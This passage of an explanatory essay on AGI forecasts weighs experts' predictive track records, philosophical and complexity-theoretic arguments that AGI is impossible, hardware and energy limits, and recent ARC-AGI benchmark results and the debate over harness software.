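The site picks the loudest claims, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of these people's accuracy. Altman's claim is also vague enough that a more lenient grader might have counted it as correct. Hinton was wrong even though software did become good at finding disease in many kinds of scan, because radiologists also decide which scans to order, discuss findings with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

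Driverless cars followed a similar course. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still do nearly all the driving. The AI researchers also became more cautious about some jobs. Grace and colleagues report that their forecast dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, though their date for automating AI researchers moved earlier.

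The wider economy shows little evidence for the optimists' view so far. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Some AI Digest respondents had expected job losses to make AI a leading public worry in 2025, which helps explain why a few of them forecast that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's top problem.

The American public made the boldest forecast. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 people, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* asked when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The answers, combined in the same way as those in AI Impacts' surveys, gave a 50% chance by 2026. The definition includes physical work, and nobody has shown a machine that meets it.

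This doesn't refute a forecast that gave even odds. In 2016, AI researchers had forecast 2061 for a stricter definition, so the public's median will have been closer if the event happens before about mid-2043, though that would not make it a good forecast. Most respondents had no technical training, and GovAI found that those with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates.

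### How have the skeptics done?

Skeptics make fewer testable predictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading critic of large language models, is an exception. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made the following year. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. He was clearly wrong, though nearly everyone else also failed to foresee that progress.

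Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gave no deadline, which makes it harder to grade. If the title meant that progress would soon stall, it was wrong, since the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. If it meant that deep learning would not reach AGI, the question is still open.

His bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is much more precise. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks at the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The bet is still open, with a year left.

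People who doubted that AI would quickly transform the economy have a better record than those who doubted its abilities. They were right about GDP and radiologists. But many of them agreed on these points with forecasters who expect AGI soon, so the successes don't favour either side in the dispute over AGI.

### Why were the forecasts too slow?

Todd identifies two mistakes in his own early forecasts. The first was to assume benchmark scores would rise in a straight line when progress was closer to exponential. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight-line forecast gives 12% two years later, while continued doubling gives 64%. Low scores therefore make a hard benchmark look further from being solved than it is.

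Benchmark scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, and forecasters can also overestimate progress near the top. Many AI Digest respondents expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified to climb quickly to about 90% because they were already rising steeply. They reached only 81% that year.

Todd's second mistake was to expect a return to an older, slower trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. The LEAP time-horizon forecasts appear to contain the same error. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026 the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours:

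log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months

METR's current estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, would give about 7.5 hours by the end of the year, while Todd forecast six. Progress accelerated again, though expecting a fast trend to slow is usually sensible and would have been right if 2024 had been a brief spurt. Even Lifland and colleagues, who already expected AI to speed up its own development, called the acceleration at Anthropic "very unexpected".

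AI may also be harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions (0.88 against 1.25). But he acknowledges that Metaculus may just have chosen harder questions about AI.

### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

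Some evidence suggests that people who forecast well on one subject also do well on others, but Levermore found no evidence on whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over decades. The AI Digest survey gives a reason to doubt that it does. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did only slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

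This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil could predict every test score correctly and still keep his date, because he thinks much of the work of reaching AGI would remain even after AI systems scored highly. But a forecaster who chose a late date because they expected slow progress in mathematics ought to move it earlier.

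Revenue from AI is a better test of that disagreement than another benchmark would be, because customers pay for work they find useful. This revenue has grown faster than either side expected, which is evidence against the view that AI is only getting better at tests. But companies can earn a great deal from a system that does only part of many jobs, while AGI has to do nearly all of every office job.

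In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every human task, came before their date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics like Navier–Stokes. AI has now solved such a problem but still can't do every human task. Either HLMI is much closer than researchers thought, or solving such problems takes less general ability than they assumed. We can't tell which from their forecasting record.

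## Is the digital computer the wrong kind of machine for AGI?

All the forecasts described so far assume that AGI will run on digital computers. If no program on such a machine could ever produce AGI, their dates would have no basis, however accurately the forecasters had predicted test scores and revenue.

Some skeptics argue from principle that minds do something no program can do, or that nobody could find the right program in a realistic time. Each argument relies on an unproved premise. Other skeptics point to chips' energy use and to slowing improvement in their design. Their case is better, but it supports later dates for AGI, not the conclusion that it will never come.

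### Uncomputable and intractable problems

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Given enough time, this simple device can carry out any calculation that a digital computer can. A problem is computable if a single machine of this kind gives the right answer for every input.

Some problems are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written a program H that always got this right:

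1. Write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. Make D do the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If D stops, it must run forever, and if it runs forever, it must stop.

This is a contradiction, so H can't exist, and faster hardware makes no difference. But the proof only rules out a procedure that works for every program. People and computers can easily tell that many particular programs will stop.

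Other problems are computable but would take far too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*². If the number of steps doubles with each extra unit of input, the problem soon becomes hopeless. The times in this table are for a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second:

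| Input size | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 10¹⁵ | A thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 200 | 40,000 | 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ years |

A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more units of input in the same time.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human minds can do something uncomputable. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier about formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules. His argument runs as follows:

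1. A machine that does arithmetic follows fixed rules, so the statements it can establish are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". Proving the formula would make it false, so a consistent system can't prove it. The formula is therefore true.
3. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the formula is true.
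4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human understanding is not computable and suggested that the brain relies on physical processes that science has not yet discovered.

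The third step is the weak point. Gödel's theorem shows that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the formula is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a few axioms of arithmetic, but a system that reproduced everything a mathematician can establish would probably be far too complicated for anyone to check.

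It is also doubtful that human minds are consistent, an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses. Mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Turing made a similar point in his 1950 paper, noting that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits.

Penrose's second book also contains a subtler argument, which Chalmers (*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, 1995) found more interesting. Suppose that a mathematician is equivalent to a formal system F and knows that her reasoning is sound. If she learned that she was F, she could conclude that F remains sound when the statement "I am F" is added to it. She could then see that the Gödel formula of this larger system is true. But the larger system, which is supposed to capture everything she can work out, can't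 prove that formula.

A reasoner who is certain of her own soundness, and who can reason about her own beliefs, runs into paradox whether or not she is a machine. The assumption that she knows she is sound can therefore produce the contradiction on its own, though Penrose blames the assumption that she is a formal system.

Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it. Wesley Wrigley is a recent example, according to LSE (2024). Even *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel-style limits to large language models, concedes that human mathematical reasoning has the same limits if it can be modelled as a finite formal system.

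The theorem also has little to do with how AI systems work. A language model runs on a machine that follows rules exactly, but the sentences it produces are not a consistent set of theorems. It can guess, contradict itself and correct a mistake, as a mathematician can. Mathematicians also rarely need to step outside a formal system. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, lies within Lean's formal system. Mathematics, which Penrose used as his main evidence that people can do what computers can't, is now one of AI's strongest subjects.

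### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, set it out as numbered premises in a review. In a shortened form based on Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, it runs:

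1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons for the third premise. Complex systems are "non-ergodic", which means that averaging over time and space loses information about them. They are also "non-Markovian", which means that what they do next depends on more than their last few steps. Small errors in a model therefore grow exponentially, and the model soon stops matching the real system.

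Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully, when they needed to show that nobody ever could. The halting problem has been proved impossible to solve in this stronger sense, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for modelling complex systems. They argue that success would require a mathematical advance greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport points out that people before calculus could not have imagined calculus either.

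His objection to the first premise matters more. AGI has to do what people do, but it doesn't have to copy how any particular brain does it. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. People act on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport argues that they have to, because nobody could take in everything.

A computer can imitate the behavior of a complex system without being able to predict what that system will do. Weather forecasting programs can generate realistic weather for as long as they run, but errors grow so fast that no computer can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon three months from now. An emulation of one person's brain would also drift away from what that person actually did, but it could still behave like a person.

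Developers have already tested part of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models have since passed the Turing test. In 2023, Rapaport still thought that such models lacked real understanding and that AGI would also need other methods, but he saw no evidence that those methods would be uncomputable.

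These replies don't answer one part of the case. In a non-ergodic world, the future may differ from anything in the training data, so a system that has learned only from the past may fail. This is a serious concern about deep learning, but people face the same world, and the concern doesn't depend on what kind of machine runs the program.

### A proof that learning is intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

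They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and the behavior that people show in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program of limited size that chooses human-like behavior slightly more often than chance:

probability of a human-like response ≥ (human-like responses ÷ possible responses) + a small margin

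If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and her program has to do only a little better. The learning method doesn't have to produce such a program every time she runs it. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building human-like AI in the real world must be at least as hard as this task, which is intractable even under these conditions.

The proof works by contradiction:

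1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of inputs paired with yes-or-no answers. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling which is the case is intractable.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behavior.
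3. Test the resulting program on new samples. If it does better than chance, the perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly doesn't.
4. Her method would then solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard, which is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe no fast procedure exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

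The problem is in the second step. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate, including some as scrambled as the output of a cryptographic code. Human behavior is much more structured. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the sentences people write mostly follow grammar. A method could therefore learn human behavior without being able to learn every scrambled pattern, and so without solving Perfect-vs-Chance.

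The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Guerzhoy shows how little this implies by applying the same proof to photographs instead of human behavior. It would then be intractable to learn to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, but neural networks have been able to do this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average.

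His objection also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low passing mark make it easier, but her method must work on any pattern, which makes it harder, perhaps by much more.

Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, so some human behavior might be as hard to learn as a cipher. But anyone repairing the proof this way would have to show that these cases matter. No learner could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, for example, and nobody would expect an AGI to do so.

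*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and rejects all practical conclusions from complexity theory, because the theory's results mostly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. This objection is partly unfair to van Rooij and colleagues, whose proof also covers methods that use chance and sometimes fail. But the objection about solving every case is right, and the proof fails on that point.

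None of this shows that human-level ability can be learned from data, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Children acquire it from far less data than a language model is trained on, so at least one kind of learner has suitable starting assumptions. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them, and engineers may not find equivalents quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues add that AI systems which seem human-like behave quite differently from people in rigorous tests. They may well be right, but a system could meet LEAP's definition of AGI while behaving nothing like a human.

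### The Chinese room is about understanding

The best-known philosophical argument against AI has no bearing on what machines will be able to do. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as excellent answers. Searle argued:

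1. A computer running a program does what the man does, which is to manipulate symbols by their shape.
2. The man follows the rules perfectly but understands no Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that the man, the book and the room together might understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this. But the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If a program could do a lawyer's work as well as the room answers in Chinese, it would pass that part of LEAP's test, whether or not it understood the law.

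Searle, too, thought that some machines can think. Rapaport quotes him as writing in the same 1980 paper that "our bodies with our brains" are machines. He claimed that a machine needs the right physical powers, as well as the right program, to have a mind. That doesn't fit Fisher and Severini's description of him as believing that only biological evolution can produce intelligence.

Someone could argue instead that a system without understanding will eventually make mistakes that a person would not. That prediction about performance would be relevant to AGI, but it needs evidence from tests, which the Chinese room can't provide.

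### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

The hardware arguments start with the layout of computers. Most data is kept in memory, separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and moving it between the two takes time and energy.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. Suppose it runs a language model with 60 billion weights, each stored in one byte:

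- To produce one word, the chip has to read all 60 billion bytes, which takes about 20 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic, at about two operations per weight, takes about 0.12 milliseconds.

If the chip served a single user, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them.

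Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let large models run on cheaper hardware, built a case against AGI partly on this problem. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which he published in December 2025, Dettmers argued:

1. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the cost of moving data falls much more slowly. Memory already takes up most of the area of a chip.
2. The performance that a dollar buys from AI chips peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers.
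3. Steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply much of that growth, and without them the cost itself must grow exponentially.
4. Scaling will therefore become physically infeasible within one or two years.

Chips have reduced their precision from 32 bits for each number to 16, then 8, then 4. Each halving lets a chip move twice as many numbers in the same time, so the three together gave an eightfold gain. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and Dettmers's own research suggests that going below about four bits loses too much accuracy.

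### How fast is computing capacity still growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

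These figures don't refute Dettmers, because companies can add capacity by buying more chips as well as better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to separate the two. It covers 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025 and reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their cost and power use each doubled every year.

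Performance doubled every nine months, or 1⅓ times a year, while spending doubled once a year. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every three years, as did performance per watt. Dettmers was wrong that performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018, but about three quarters of the growth in performance came from spending more money and using more power.

The effect on AGI dates depends on what stops. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI measured, the results are:

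| What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute | A date ten years away becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, higher spending and better algorithms | 7.6-fold | 10 years |
| Higher spending and better algorithms | 6-fold | About 11 years |
| Better algorithms only | 3-fold | About 18 years |

Even if chips never improved again, the date would therefore move by only about a year. A halt in spending would matter much more. It would probably slow progress in algorithms too, so 18 years may be too short.

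Money and electricity are already becoming harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The largest AI system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts. If power use kept doubling every year, the largest system would need about 10 gigawatts by spring 2030. That is about as much as all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

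Companies could also make better use of the chips they have. Dan Fu of Together AI, which sells AI computing, answered Dettmers's essay a week after it appeared. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems that answer users often use less than 10%. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, equal to about fifteen months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of 3.6-fold a year. The real gain would be smaller because, as Dettmers says, much of the waste comes from moving data. Better use of existing chips therefore could not replace growth in hardware for long.

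As of December 2026, Dettmers's two-year prediction about the limits of scaling has one year left. He had also suggested that AI might be reaching a plateau, but the mathematics results and METR's time horizons since then show no sign of one.

Even if he is right about those limits, his conclusion doesn't follow. Exponentially rising costs rule out AGI only if it is still many steps away, and he doesn't estimate how many. He also observes that small companies such as Moonshot AI have built models nearly as good as the best with far fewer resources, which suggests that better methods can make up for less hardware. His definition of AGI includes physical work, so part of his case concerns the cost of training robots. That part doesn't apply to definitions like LEAP's that cover only office work.

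### Twenty watts against three hundred megawatts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. The Colossus supercomputer drew 15 million times as much power in March 2025. In a forum comment he wrote as a PhD student, Dettmers said the brain's computing density was many orders of magnitude beyond anything engineers could build from silicon, because silicon that dense would overheat.

The brain's advantage is clearest in learning. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours over 30 years, and Colossus would use that much in about a minute. A 100-day training run on Colossus at full power would use as much energy as 137,000 brains do in 30 years.

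But developers can train a model once and run many copies, which changes the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that a single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. A 1,000-watt oven uses 10,000 joules in that time, as much as a brain uses in a little over eight minutes. If a person would need longer than that to answer the question, the machine uses less energy than the person's brain. Long tasks for AI agents use much more energy than a single query, so this doesn't hold for all work.

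LEAP's test limits an AI's cost but not its energy use, so a machine could use far more energy than a brain and still count as AGI. An AI that replaced a professional paid $50 an hour could cost up to $250 an hour. If a tenth of that paid for electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the AI could draw 250 kilowatts continuously, 12,500 times as much as a brain.

The brain's efficiency shows that physics allows a much more efficient machine than a present-day data center, but that doesn't mean AGI requires one.

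### What would a different machine change?

Engineers are working on several alternatives to conventional digital chips. To judge them, it helps to separate a procedure from the thing that carries it out. Van Rooij and colleagues use the example of sorting a list, which brains, computers, water pipes or groups of people can all do by the same method. A new machine can sort faster or more efficiently without being able to sort anything new.

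Neuromorphic chips imitate the layout of the brain. They put small amounts of memory beside each processing unit, and their artificial neurons send brief pulses only when they have a signal to pass on. Less data has to move, and idle parts use little power. That could greatly reduce the overhead Dettmers describes, at least for suitable programs. But an ordinary computer can simulate every pulse, so a neuromorphic chip can't compute anything that an ordinary one can't. Developers would also have to adapt training methods designed for conventional chips.

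Analog chips represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltage. A memory cell can store a weight as an electrical conductance, and the current through the cell is then the input voltage multiplied by that weight. Currents that flow into the same wire add up:

output current = (weight₁ × voltage₁) + (weight₂ × voltage₂) + …

An analog chip can do the main calculation in a neural network where the weights are stored, without fetching them. But electrical noise limits its precision, and converting the results back into digital form uses energy. In theory, an analog machine with infinitely precise weights could compute things that no Turing machine can, but noise rules out infinite precision in any real device.

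Quantum computers come closest to being a different kind of computer. An ordinary computer can simulate one, so a quantum computer can't solve any problem that an ordinary computer couldn't solve with enough time and memory. But the simulation may take exponentially longer, because describing the state of *n* quantum bits can take 2ⁿ numbers. Some problems that seem intractable on ordinary computers, such as factoring very large numbers, are therefore tractable on quantum ones. Nobody has found a comparable gain for training neural networks.

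Computer scientists don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems quickly either. For a search through 2ⁿ possibilities with no helpful structure, the best quantum method takes about the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs. When n is 200, that is still about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too many. If van Rooij and colleagues' proof were sound, its conclusion would probably hold for quantum computers too.

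Penrose's theory would require a more radical change than any of these. If the brain uses uncomputable physics, no digital, neuromorphic or quantum computer could match it, and engineers would have to build a machine that uses the same unknown process. Nobody has found such a process in the brain or anywhere else.

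## Are language models unable to handle what is new?

Most skeptics object to the software behind today's AI, not to digital computers themselves. They think language models do well on whatever resembles their training data and badly on everything else, and that scaling only widens the range of tasks that are familiar. Such a system might draft thousands of contracts and still fail when the law changed.

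The figure usually cited with this argument comes from a survey for a March 2025 panel report on the future of AI by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

### What the 76% doubted

Scaling up usually means adding computing power and data, which is how TechSpot explained the question to its readers, and it is only one strategy. A researcher who expected AGI by 2035 from bigger models plus one new training method could still have answered "unlikely", so the result doesn't conflict with the median forecast of 2047 from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The question also sets no deadline, and "current AI approaches" could mean language models, deep learning or everything the field uses.

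Companies have also done more than scale up their models. When the report came out, models that reason at length before answering were about six months old. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning in training, given models tools such as programming environments, and run thousands of copies of a model on one problem. Even if the 76% are right about scaling, AGI could still be close.

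According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, about 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. University researchers rarely have the computing power to train the largest models, so they have some reason to hope that other things matter more than computing power, while company staff have some reason to hope the reverse.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that about 60% of the survey's respondents thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working with explicit symbols and rules. Gary Marcus has been making that case since the 1990s.

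### Marcus and the even numbers

Marcus argues that neural networks interpolate. They fill in the gaps between examples they have seen, but they don't extract a rule that holds beyond those examples. His classic demonstration was a small network that learned to copy binary numbers:

1. All the training examples are even, so the last digit is always 0.
2. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last input is always 0, so the weights leading from it never change. Meanwhile the network learns that the last output should always be 0.
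3. Given 1111, the network returns 1110. A person who had seen the same examples would probably answer 1111.

A program containing the rule "output = input" gets every case right, because the rule applies to a variable, whatever its value. Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with a component that handles symbols and rules. He and others call this neurosymbolic AI.

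The demonstration is sound, but that network was trained only on even numbers. Training data taken from much of the Internet has few gaps that clear. This makes Marcus's argument hard to test on language models, because anyone can attribute a success to a similar passage in the training data and a failure to the lack of one. A fair test needs problems deliberately designed to be new.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

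François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built such a test in 2019. He proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it gets. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat a person who has played a hundred, but by this measure the person could easily be more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

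LEAP's definition doesn't require this. A system that needed a million practice cases to learn bookkeeping could still pass LEAP's test if it then did the work well and cheaply. But jobs change, and a system that couldn't learn new ones quickly would struggle to stay above the 90th percentile in all of them.

The first two versions of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on colored grids. In an easy one, each example pairs a 3×3 grid of colored and black squares with a 9×9 grid. The large grid is made of nine blocks, one for each square of the small grid. The block for each colored square is a copy of the entire small grid, and the other blocks are black. The solver has to work out this rule from a few examples and then draw the large grid for a new small one. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or schooling.

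ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the earlier puzzles with games that have no instructions. At each step the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a list of allowed actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player must discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Scoring compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a baseline from people seeing the game for the first time, so a system that wins by long trial and error still scores badly. The baseline was originally the second-best human tester's action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early guess could rule out the shortest solution.

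### The scores since 2024

Language models did very badly on these tests at first. GPT-4o, one of the best models of mid-2024, scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1. The table gives later results. Its ARC-AGI-2 figures are from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). For ARC-AGI-3, the table includes only scores obtained with the foundation's standard software.

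| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 88% | About $4,500 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | About $12 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | About $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91% | Small contest computer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
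| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Models took five years to come close to solving ARC-AGI-1 and less than two to come close to solving ARC-AGI-2, which launched in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to mostly solved within nine months. As late as May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

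ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, deserves the least weight. ARC Prize has acknowledged that brute-force search could solve a large fraction of its puzzles, so those puzzles revealed little about general intelligence.

### Model or software?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With other software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. Constantin (2026) drew attention to this gap in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is the industry's word for the software around a model). By December the same gap had appeared in other models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

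Constantin's title goes too far, because the extra software contains no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. No leading model had got past the first level of one of these games, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves.

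According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software built for the benchmark. That distinction is sensible, and it rules out the 99% that Zeng and colleagues reported in July. Their score also covers only the public games, and the team reran the weakest games with a stronger model and kept the better score.

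Even leaving aside preserved reasoning, the best score with the standard software rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't handle anything new.

A skeptic can reply that the games are new but the type of game no longer is. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't tell how many similar games it practised on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) partly answers this. It describes a contest entry that runs an open-source language model on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection. Whatever the model had practised earlier, the agent learned the rules of each game while playing. It tried a few actions, recorded in files which rules it had confirmed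 and which it had ruled out, and planned from there. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, and none of its weights changed in response to the test games.

### Symbols that a network wrote

The successful systems write out explicit rules or programs, as Marcus predicted. ARC Prize observed that Astra turns each unfamiliar game into logical rules and invents its own shorthand to keep track of them, such as "L8: hub q2". Zeng and colleagues had models write a program simulating each game, check its predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-2 also write and test programs.

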